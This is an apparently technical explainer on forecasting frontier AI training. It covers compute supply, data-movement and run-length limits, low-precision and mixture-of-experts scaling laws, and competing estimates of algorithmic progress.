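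The C in a scaling law is the compute used in a single training run, so a forecaster who puts a company's whole compute budget into the law will predict a model that is far too large. Epoch AI finds that final training runs make up a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A company's newest model also doesn't always use the most compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although it probably spent more on developing GPT-5 once experiments are included.

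The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in frontier training runs. In an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. An older Epoch AI figure of 3.3 times a year measures growth in total capacity since 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge.

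If supply grows 2.5 times a year, frontier runs can grow fivefold a year only by lasting longer or by using a larger share of the world's chips. Longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 a year, so the share would also have to grow about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A company that started with that share and always put the same fraction of its chips into its largest run would need half the world's supply after about four years.

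The supply of chips probably won't stop fivefold growth immediately, especially since a company can move chips from experiments to its largest run. Spending is also still rising fast enough. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. But anyone who forecasts fivefold growth into the 2030s needs to explain where the chips will come from.

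### Why cheaper compute barely changes the ratio

Cheaper chips reduce the cost of an extra parameter and an extra token by the same proportion, so the developer has no reason to favour one over the other and buys more of both.

The table applies the refitted Chinchilla law to one year of growth from a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A dense model and unlimited fresh text are both unrealistic at this scale, but assuming them isolates the effect of compute.

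| Change over the year | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 trillion | 36 trillion | 15.5 | 100% |
| Same spending, better chips (1.49×) | 2.8 trillion | 44 trillion | 15.4 | 93% |
| Frontier trend without longer runs (3.6×) | 4.5 trillion | 67 trillion | 15.0 | 80% |
| Full frontier trend (5×) | 5.3 trillion | 79 trillion | 14.9 | 75% |

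Parameters and tokens both more than double in a year of frontier growth, while the ratio between them falls by only 4%, which is well within the uncertainty of the fit. A forecaster who sees developers change this ratio by a factor of two or more should look for a cause other than cheaper compute.

### When moving data limits a run

The calculation above assumes that ten times the chips do ten times the work. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use simulations to find when this assumption fails. Developers can divide the work by giving chips different parts of the text, different slices of each layer or different groups of layers. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, they can also put the separately activated groups of parameters on different chips. All of these methods require chips to exchange results.

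Chips also have to move data internally. An H100 can do about 300 multiply-add operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory, so the matrices it multiplies need to be roughly 900 numbers on each side to keep it busy. Spreading the same job over more chips gives each one smaller matrices, until the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

A developer can keep the matrices large by widening the model or increasing the batch size, the number of tokens processed before each update. But increasing the batch size beyond the critical batch size brings little benefit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of training compute. With a thousand times the compute, the best number of training tokens then grows about 32 times and the batch only 3.2 times, so the run needs ten times as many updates.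 These updates have to happen one after another, even with extra chips.

In the simulation, a three-month run on H100s starts to suffer serious utilisation losses at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. This is 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4, or a little over two years of growth at 5 times a year.

There is also a point at which adding chips no longer helps at all. It follows from four assumptions:

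1. A model with 100 layer blocks needs at least 400 consecutive matrix multiplications for each update. At 9 microseconds each, an update takes 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months has room for about 2.2 billion such updates.
3. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model can process at most 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model has about 430 trillion parameters, and 6ND comes to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

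The token limit in the third step comes from the hardware, whereas the developer chooses the ratio in the fourth. A developer who reached that limit could still use more chips by making the model wider, so the best number of tokens per parameter would fall below 20.

The same pressure applies more weakly before the limit is reached. At equal compute, a smaller model trained on more tokens is harder to spread across chips, because it has smaller matrices and needs more updates. Suppose 1% more parameters still takes 1% more chip time, but 1% more tokens takes 1.2% more. The developer should then stop adding tokens when 1% more tokens would reduce loss only 1.2 times as much as 1% more parameters. With the refitted exponents, this lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters by about 40%. The 1.2 is only an illustration, but a modest difference in chip time like this can change the ratio much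 more than a year of cheaper chips does.

Limited memory can have the opposite effect, because a developer with few chips may not be able to fit the best model into the chips' combined memory and would have to train a smaller model on more tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the largest clusters to have more than enough memory, so this mainly affects small developers.

The thresholds are very uncertain. In the simplified model, the limit scales with the square of the batch size, so a threefold error in the batch size becomes a ninefold error in the limit. Researchers at DeepSeek reported that the best batch size grows with training compute as C^0.33. Under that assumption, serious losses begin at 3 × 10³³ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Better hardware would help less. Cutting delays tenfold and adding fast links between all chips would move that point to about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Cost may become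 a limit before delays do, since 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

For training runs below about 10²⁸ FLOP, it seems reasonable to ignore data movement when choosing how to split compute between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Forecasters need a hardware utilisation figure that depends on both N and D for larger runs.

### The longest sensible training run

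Longer runs ease the data movement problem because they need fewer chips for the same compute. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, doubling the length of a run quadruples the compute it can use efficiently. But runs can't usefully keep getting longer, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and training methods.

Consider a developer with a fixed release date. A run of length t must start t years before it, with the chips and methods of that time. If these improve at a continuous rate g, starting earlier makes each day of training less productive by a factor of e^(−gt). The run's effective compute is therefore proportional to

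t · e^(−gt)

Setting the derivative to zero gives t = 1/g. Any longer run would have done better by starting later.

Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware by a factor of 1.35. The combined rate of progress is g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the longest sensible training run is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Using the newer hardware figure of 1.49 shortens the limit only to 8.0 months. Algorithmic progress affects the limit much more. The limit would be about 12 months if algorithms improved by a factor of 2 a year, and over three years if they didn't improve at all.

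Growing budgets could make waiting even more attractive, since a later run could use more chips. Epoch AI leaves this out of its main estimate because it thinks developers can add new chips partway through a run.

A run somewhat shorter or longer than the best length loses little effective compute. By the formula above, runs of 6 and 12 months both give about 94% of the effective compute of the best length, 8.6 months. Extending a run from 4.3 to 8.6 months doubles the compute C but raises effective compute by only about 21%, because the longer run has to start with older chips and methods. A forecaster who counts the full doubling as progress overstates the gain, unless the forecast also uses the methods available when the run started rather than at release.

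On current trends, Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the limit on run length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Run length then stops contributing to growth in C. If nothing else changes, C grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5, so after three years a frontier run uses 46 times the starting compute instead of 125 times.

Epoch AI says run length has provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If run length grows 1.4 times while total compute grows 5 times, its share on a logarithmic scale is closer to a fifth, so the slowdown might be milder than the older figure suggests. Developers could offset the slowdown by building clusters faster or training across several sites, but both put more chips on the same run, which brings it closer to the data movement limits.

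### Lu's law with time built in

Lu combines improving efficiency and the scaling curve in one formula. It assumes that a developer spends the same physical resources every year, while the compute those resources supply doubles r times a year. After t years, excess loss as a fraction of its starting value is

X(t) = (1 + (2^(rt) − 1)/(r · ln 2))^(−κ)

The expression in the outer brackets is the total compute accumulated so far, relative to one year's worth at the start. The exponent κ, which Lu sets to 0.063, determines how fast excess loss falls as compute grows. If efficiency never improves, the expression in the brackets is 1 + t.

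With efficiency doubling every two years, r is 0.5. After five years,

X(5) = (1 + (2^2.5 − 1)/(0.5 × 0.693))^(−0.063) = 14.4^(−0.063) = 0.85

Without any doublings, X(5) = 6^(−0.063) = 0.89, so excess loss falls to 89% of its starting value, compared with 85% with regular doublings. Lu uses this kind of calculation to argue that continued progress requires repeated gains in efficiency, because otherwise each improvement takes more time, power and hardware than the last.

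Lu presents this as an interpretation of the existing scaling law, with no new fit to data. The percentages depend heavily on the chosen exponent. The value 0.063 is close to Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for total loss, but Lu's formula describes excess loss. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, the percentages become 62% and 73%.

Lu's efficiency term covers number formats, model architecture and software as well as chips, so a forecaster who uses it should not count those gains again elsewhere.

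The formula fits a single training run poorly because it adds up all the compute supplied since the start. A run that used five years of accumulated compute would last far longer than the sensible length of about nine months. With regular doublings, a new run started in year five with the same length and physical resources as the first has 5.7 times the original compute, rather than 14.4 times. At Lu's exponent, this reduces excess loss to 90% of the first run's. Without doublings, excess loss doesn't fall at all, because the new run has no more compute than the first.

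## Correcting the cost formula for low-precision arithmetic and sparse models

The formula C = 6ND assumes that every parameter is used for every token and that every operation takes the same amount of compute. Modern training breaks both assumptions. Developers do much of the arithmetic with fewer bits per number, so each operation takes less compute but is less exact, and they build models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Both changes alter how much compute each parameter requires and how much it reduces the loss, so they shift the compute-optimal model size and amount of training data.

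### What shorter numbers save and cost

A computer stores each number as a string of bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits 256, and four bits 16. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits and less data movement, so a chip can do more operations per second with them, ideally twice as many each time the number of bits is halved.

The speed-up depends on the chip having circuits for the short format. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a model with 4-bit parameters on chips that lack 4-bit circuits. The chips had to unpack the numbers first, which became one of the most time-consuming steps. The speed-up also requires both inputs to a multiplication to be in the short format, so a developer who wants faster training has to round the model's intermediate results as well as its parameters.

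Rounding introduces errors, and the main way to reduce them is to scale numbers in small groups. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains how this works in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. Its only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scale that maps its largest number to 6. If the largest is 0.12, the scale is 0.02, and a value of 0.07 (3.5 times the scale) has to become 0.06 or 0.08. Always rounding such values the same way would bias training. The method therefore rounds the gradients, which the optimizer uses to adjust the parameters, up or down at random so that the errors average out.

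### A scaling law with precision in it

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, treat rounding as a loss of parameters. If a model trains with P bits, their law is

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D^β

N_eff = N·(1 − e^(−P/γ))³

C = (6/16)·N·D·P

The constant γ sets how sensitive the model is to rounding. The expression is cubed because rounding affects three sets of values: the parameters, the activations and the attention layers' key-value cache. The cost formula assumes that time per operation is proportional to the number of bits, and it reduces to 6ND at 16 bits.

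The full fit uses a separate sensitivity and offset for each of the three parts, and gives an N_eff/N of 0.99 at 16 bits, 0.83 at 8 bits and 0.19 at 4 bits. Precision changes both the parameter multiplier g_N and the cost per operation, so the overall gain from training at P bits instead of 16 is 16/P times the ratio of N_eff/N at P bits to its value at 16 bits. The table applies this to the refitted Chinchilla law, for hardware that could supply 6 × 10²³ FLOP at 16 bits.

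| Precision | Effective compute | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.00× | 74 billion | 1.36 trillion | 18 |
| 8-bit | 1.67× | 115 billion | 1.74 trillion | 15 |
| 4-bit | 0.77× | 335 billion | 1.19 trillion | 3.6 |

For a given compute budget, 8-bit training allows twice as many operations as 16-bit and loses about a sixth of the effective parameters, which is a net gain. Four-bit training allows four times as many operations but loses four fifths of the effective parameters, so it does worse than 16-bit. The best precision maximises N_eff/(N·P), and because this expression doesn't contain C, the best precision is the same at every budget. Kumar and colleagues estimate it at 7 to 8 bits. If the model's size is fixed in advance, however, the best precision rises slowly with compute, because extra bits are then the only way to add effective parameters.

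The recommended ratio depends on the form of the law. Kumar and colleagues put the whole effect of low precision into N_eff for simplicity, but a version with separate multipliers for parameters and data predicted held-out runs slightly better (explaining 84% of the variation instead of 82%). *Quartet* (2025) also fits two multipliers for 4-bit training. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes a rival approach that leaves N unchanged and adds a separate error term to the loss. If rounding makes both tokens and parameters less useful, the best ratio falls less than in the table.

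The 7-to-8-bit estimate also depends on the rounding method. By the formula, 4-bit training would beat 8-bit training if N_eff/N at 4 bits rose from 0.19 to above 0.41. *QuEST* (2025), which uses a better rounding method, finds that the best precision is about 4 bits. The best precision will therefore probably keep changing as methods change.

### Results from 8-bit and 4-bit training

Kumar and colleagues fitted their law to 465 small runs of at most 26 billion tokens. They simulated the rounding and applied it only when the model made predictions, whereas real low-precision training also rounds the calculations that update the parameters. Larger tests have since measured how much low precision raises loss compared with 16-bit training.

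The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares 8-bit training with higher-precision training on two models, one with 16 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with 230 billion parameters trained on about 0.9 trillion. The difference in loss stayed below 0.25%. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no earlier large open model had used 8-bit training. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that DeepSeek still kept the most sensitive parts in higher precision, including the attention operations and the output layer.

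Nvidia then moved to 4-bit training. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, and its loss closely tracked that of an 8-bit run. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extended the method to a 550-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens, but kept the final 15% of the network and several other parts in higher precision.

Closing a loss gap of less than 1% can take a lot of compute, because most of the loss is irreducible. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the excess over the irreducible loss is only 8% of the total at 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The last column of the table below converts each gap on that basis. The conversion is rough because these models used different text and budgets.

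| Test | Format | Rise in loss over 16-bit | Equivalent loss of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 trial runs | 8-bit | below 0.25% | up to 16% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4-bit | below 0.4% | up to 24% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30 billion parameters | 4-bit | below 0.81% | up to 42% |
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion parameters | 4-bit | below 1.2% | up to 55% |

The last two rows come from *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), which trained each model on a trillion tokens in both formats. This comparison is stricter than the one for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had no complete 16-bit run. Nvidia instead took three partly trained versions of the model, switched them to 16 bits and continued training for 74 billion tokens. This method can miss lasting damage from the earlier 4-bit training.

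The loss penalty from 4-bit training depends heavily on the recipe. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), six 4-bit recipes for the same 8-billion-parameter model ended with losses between 0.87% and 2.88% above the 16-bit loss. Agrusa and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens when they used 4 bits in every layer, and their ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion. A precision law fitted to short runs could easily miss such effects.

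For 8-bit training, a perfect doubling of speed, less the 16% in the table, gives a gain of about 1.7, which matches Kumar and colleagues' law. The gain from 4-bit training is much less certain. If 4-bit training were a full four times as fast, the gain would be threefold after allowing for Nemotron 3 Ultra's gap. But *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that 4-bit training of a small model was only about 20% faster overall than 16-bit training. Under the refitted law, a speed-up that small is worthwhile only if 4-bit training raises the loss by less than about 0.26%.

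Large models probably gain more speed from 4-bit training than small ones, because they spend more of their time on big matrix multiplications. Developers can also switch to 16 bits near the end of training, which recovers much of the lost accuracy. *Dory1.0-4B* did this after 4.5 trillion of its 6 trillion scheduled tokens. Until someone publishes both the speed and the final loss of the same large run, a forecaster should use a wide range for the gain from 4-bit training, including no gain.

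### Compressing a model after training

Developers often train in 16 bits and round the parameters afterwards, to make the model cheaper to run. Kumar and colleagues found that this does more harm to overtrained models, which have seen more tokens than the compute-optimal split calls for. They estimate the extra loss as

δ = C_T · (D^0.51/N^0.34) · e^(−P_post/γ_post)

where P_post is the number of bits after compression, and C_T and γ_post are fitted constants. Ten times the tokens raises the penalty 3.2 times for a model of the same size. At some point, another token adds more to this penalty than it removes from the training loss, so further training makes the compressed model worse.

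The pattern held for three compression methods, in experiments with up to about 1,000 tokens per parameter. The effect hardly matters at 8 bits, where it would take an unrealistically large amount of data to cause harm, but it becomes noticeable at about 5 bits for heavily overtrained models. Models trained in low precision degrade less because their parameters have already adapted to rounding. So a developer who plans to train a small model on a lot of text and run it in 4 bits should include δ when choosing N and D, or train in low precision from the start.

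### How sparse models work

In a dense Transformer, each layer has a feed-forward block, which holds most of the layer's parameters and processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this block with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores all the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up those experts' outputs, weighted by score. Developers train the router along with the rest of the model. They have to keep the load balanced, since otherwise a few experts get most of the tokens and the rest get little training.

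The active parameters, N_act, are those that work on a given token, and they determine the training compute:

C ≈ 6·N_act·D

The total parameter count, N_tot, determines how much memory the model needs. The model's sparsity, S = 1 − N_act/N_tot, is the share of its parameters that are inactive. An extra inactive parameter adds almost no computation in this formula, but it lets the model store more information.

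### Scaling laws with sparsity as a variable

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, add two terms to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N_tot^α + B/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ·N_tot^γ)

Here δ and γ are new fitted exponents, unrelated to the symbols in the precision law. Both new terms grow as the active share 1 − S shrinks. They express the cost of giving each token less computation, and the last one matters less for larger models. (Abnar and colleagues measure sparsity as the share of inactive experts, which is close to the share of inactive parameters.)

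At a fixed compute budget, they found that sparser models reach a lower loss. The best sparse model has more total parameters than the best dense one but fewer active parameters, and it trains on more tokens. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found the same pattern in models with up to 79 billion total parameters. Their law includes a further variable for how finely the developer divides the experts. Minimising the loss under this law at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, with each expert a quarter as wide as the dense block it replaces, gives these optima:

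| Inactive share | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 billion | 0.96 billion | 105 billion | 110 | 55 | 1.88 |
| 90% | 5.9 billion | 0.59 billion | 171 billion | 290 | 29 | 1.79 |
| 95% | 9.7 billion | 0.48 billion | 207 billion | 430 | 21 | 1.76 |
| 98% | 19 billion | 0.38 billion | 262 billion | 690 | 14 | 1.73 |

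As sparsity rises, the optimal number of tokens per active parameter increases and the optimal number per total parameter decreases, so neither ratio gives a fixed rule like Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter.

It is much less clear how these ratios change with compute. Under the same law, the best ratio at 95% sparsity is about 750 tokens per active parameter for 10²⁰ FLOP and 430 for 6 × 10²⁰. At 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would be below 30. That last figure deserves little weight because it extrapolates to 5,000 times more compute and relies on coefficients that Sarkar and colleagues say their data don't determine individually. With exponents like those of the refitted Chinchilla law, the ratio would barely change.

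Developers have followed these laws by building sparser models. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), an engineer's notes on the Chinese model Kimi K2, reports that its developers found that adding experts lowered the loss at fixed compute. Kimi K2 has 384 experts per layer, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3, and both models activate 8. Kimi K2's 2026 successor, Kimi K3, activates 16 of 896, according to Kimi (2026).

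### Where memory and hardware stop the trend

If compute were the only limit, the best sparsity in these studies would always be the highest one tested, but memory also limits a model's total size. When that size is fixed, Abnar and colleagues find that the best sparsity is below the maximum for all but the largest models and falls as the compute budget grows. This is because extra compute can only go into training on more tokens, which brings diminishing returns, or into activating more of the model for each token.

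*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fitted a law to over 280 training runs and found that sparse models can outperform dense ones even when both are limited to the same memory. A sparse model needs less compute per token than a dense model of the same total size, so it can train on more text with the same compute budget.

Sparse models also use hardware less efficiently, because tokens have to travel between the chips that hold different experts, and each expert works on smaller matrices. Sarkar and colleagues estimate that, on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, the model with the lowest predicted loss takes 1.70 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse model they considered. They correct for this by replacing the fixed budget C with the compute that the cluster can deliver at each design's utilisation.

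In an example with 32 chips and five days of training, the ordinary law gives an optimal model with 98.5% of its parameters inactive, but the cluster can't finish the prescribed training for any model sparser than 96%. Choosing the design by the compute the cluster can deliver in that time gives a lower sparsity and a predicted loss 0.031 below what the 98.5% model could reach in the same five days. The best sparsity therefore depends on the network between the chips, and it may rise as that network improves.

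Sparsity can also improve a model's abilities less than the lower loss suggests. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss, possibly because the sparser models do less computation per token.

### DeepSeek-V3 and two models of 2026

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was

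C = 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using the total parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times too high. Most of the operations used 8-bit numbers, so the run is equivalent to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 16 bits under Kumar and colleagues' cost formula.

The model was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, or 22 per total parameter. The first ratio is 20 times what the Chinchilla rule recommends and the second is close to it, but the rule comes from dense models, so it doesn't apply directly to either ratio.

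For 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the refitted Chinchilla law recommends a dense model with 176 billion parameters and 3.1 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's excess loss would be 16% higher than this dense model's if only its active parameters counted, and 40% lower if its inactive parameters counted equally. The actual difference lies between these two figures, and sparse scaling laws are used to estimate it. In the earlier notation, sparsity multiplies the value of each active parameter by a factor g_N between 1 and 18.

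*Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives the figures for a sparse model trained in 4 bits. The parameter counts for the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the number of tokens comes from The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
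| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 364 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 673 | 21 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on far more data per active parameter than Nemotron 3 Ultra, but on less data per parameter when all parameters are counted. Comparisons of these ratios across years should use the same count for every model, because a change from dense to sparse models can otherwise look like a change in how much text developers use.

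### Counting a cheaper number format once

Suppose a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training. The chips' advertised peak speed doubles, so a forecaster who uses the 8-bit figure counts twice as much compute. If the forecaster also counts 8-bit training as an algorithmic improvement worth a factor of 2, effective compute appears to quadruple, when it really grows by a factor of about 1.7. Using the refitted law, the forecaster would then predict a 22% drop in excess loss instead of the correct 9%.

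To avoid this, the forecaster can enter the doubled speed once, as a larger C, and the rounding errors as a g_N of 0.83. Multiplying the two gives the correct 1.7. Alternatively, the forecaster can use Lu's separate efficiency term and let C always stand for the work of a dense model in a single number format. The chip trend of 49% a year cited earlier already adjusts for the number of bits, so a forecast built on it has to add the speed-up from shorter numbers separately.

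A forecaster can make a similar mistake with sparse models by putting total parameters into the Chinchilla formula and then adding a compute-equivalent gain for mixture of experts. This counts the benefit of the inactive parameters twice, because the total already includes them.

The gain from shorter numbers also can't continue for long. Going from 16 bits to 4 takes only two halvings, and developers of large models have already made both. A forecast that includes this speed-up in a yearly growth rate for hardware or algorithms will project savings that the remaining number formats can't provide.

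## Estimating how much algorithms have improved

Shorter number formats and sparse models are two of many changes that let developers get more out of the same compute. Since 2012, developers have also replaced the architecture, the optimizer and many smaller parts of the training recipe. A forecaster needs to know how fast these changes raise the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers have estimated the rate by comparing models from different years and by training old and new designs side by side. Their estimates range from about 1.1 to 60 times a year, partly because the researchers measured different things.

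### A trend fitted to past models

The best-known estimate comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They collected results from 2012 to 2023 on three standard test texts and kept about 231 models whose size, training data, date and test loss they could establish. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula with an allowance for time:

L = (A/N^α)·e^(−at) + (B/D^β)·e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which the model-size and data penalties shrink when N and D are fixed. Since g_D divides the data penalty by g_D^β, g_D grows at rate b/β. Likewise, g_N grows at rate a/α. Effective compute therefore grows at rate a/α + b/β.

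In the study's preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best of about 90 versions of the formula gives 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Anson Ho, a lead author of the study, later reported a recalculation with updated data in an Epoch AI newsletter post. It widens the interval further, to between 1.5 and 64 times a year, or a halving every 2 to 21 months. The usual summary of "three times a year" leaves out most of this uncertainty.

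The trend from 2014 to 2023, when extrapolated, implies a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, while training compute grew about a millionfold. No comparison in the dataset shows a methods gain that large. A direct comparison would need a model from about 2014 trained with an enormous amount of compute, and probably nobody has trained one.

According to the fit, most of the improvement in methods comes from better use of data. Ho and colleagues estimated each factor's share using Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Between a recurrent network of 2012 and GPT-3, better use of data accounts for 16.8% of the improvement and better use of parameters for 2.1%. The rest comes from larger models and more text. In all their comparisons, better use of data contributes roughly seven times as much as better use of parameters.

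The split between g_N and g_D strongly affects the best ratio of tokens to parameters. At 6 × 10²³ FLOP, that ratio is 18 under the refitted Chinchilla law. After a year of progress at 2.7 times, it would be about 7 if the whole gain came through g_D and 48 if it came through g_N. Anson Ho reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the gain to parameters instead of data, although the overall rate stayed fairly stable. The optimizer experiments described earlier give the original split some support, because their gains also came mainly through data. But a forecaster should still treat the historical fit as evidence about the product g_N·g_D, not about either multiplier alone.

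The fit also can't distinguish better training text from better use of the same text. Both appear as growth in g_D.

### Benchmarks and catch-up progress

Later studies mostly use benchmark scores instead of loss, which makes it easier to include recent models and the effects of post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A single benchmark covers only a few years, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100%. They link the benchmarks through models that took several of them, using the formula

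score = σ(s·(m − d))

where m is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, s sets how sharply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

One study estimates algorithmic progress by assuming that capability equals k·log C + q, where C is compute and q is the quality of the methods and data. If q rises by Δq in a year, the old methods would need e^(Δq/k) times the compute to match the new ones. The study's main estimate is a factor of 6 per year, with intervals ranging from 2 to 50 depending on which family of models is used to estimate k. The main analysis estimates k from only 12 models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama. An error in k matters a lot because k is in the exponent. If k were a third smaller, the estimate would rise from 6 to about 15.

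*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, gives a much higher estimate. For each of a set of score thresholds on an index of ten benchmarks, it finds the models that set successive records for reaching the threshold with the least compute, and fits a line to the falling requirement. It estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year between 2023 and 2025 at the median threshold, and by 57 using a weighted average.

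The results for individual thresholds range from 2 to 30,000 times a year. One reader objected that models such as Grok 3, which used a lot of compute relative to their ability, make later models look efficient. In reply, the author removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted average fell to 44. So the median seems reasonably robust, but the headline figure of 60 depends on how much weight the extreme thresholds get.

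An extreme threshold can make estimates of algorithmic progress misleading. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88%, close to the best models of the time, halved every 0.67 months. Those are gains of about 3 times and 250,000 times a year. Near the frontier, the first model to reach a threshold may be inefficient and the next may follow within weeks, so the slope is weak evidence of a lasting trend. Anson Ho gives a similar example from 2025. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute, and a fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹² times a year.

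Catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to repeat what another model has already done, also differs from the progress that matters for a scaling law. Followers can train on output from the original model, and the usual estimates leave out the compute used to train that original. Followers can also use less compute in training and more when the model runs. MIRI's full post checks its trend against two models from the Chinese developer Qwen, released 7.5 months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it was more expensive to run because it wrote many more tokens before answering. A company that trains the most capable model yet has no stronger model to copy, so it can't count on the same gains.

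Anson Ho's best guess is that training efficiency, including post-training, improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He mentions a reason to doubt a rate that high, which is that it implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with fairly similar designs released almost six years apart. Another comparison in the same post suggests a lower rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, because OpenAI's small 2025 model gpt-oss-20b did far better than GPT-3 on a standard knowledge test with the same training compute.

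| Estimate | What it tracks | Years | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss after pre-training | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark scale | Up to 2025 | 6× | 2–50× |
| MIRI, overall judgement | Catch-up on a benchmark index | 2023–2025 | 20× | 2–200× |
| Anson Ho's best guess | All training, with post-training | Current | 10× | 2–50× |

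Several other estimates are near the bottom of this range, but they support one another less than their agreement suggests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that imply halving times of 6 to 8 months: the 2024 trend in loss, a guess by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and the falling price of running models. The 2024 estimate is the closest match for a law that predicts loss. The higher rates suit forecasts of benchmark scores, but they already include part of the gain from post-training, so adding the full gain would count that part twice.

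### When developers aren't equally good

The formula that includes time assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that this assumption can't be right and could bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction.

If the developers with the best methods also train on the most text, part of the benefit of their methods shows up in the fit as a benefit of more text. The estimate of β is then too high, so the estimated rate of progress, b/β, is too low. The opposite can happen if a developer with good methods can lead the market using a modest amount of text, while a rival with weaker methods has to compensate by using more. Extra text then appears to help less than it does, so the estimate of β is too low and progress looks faster than it was.

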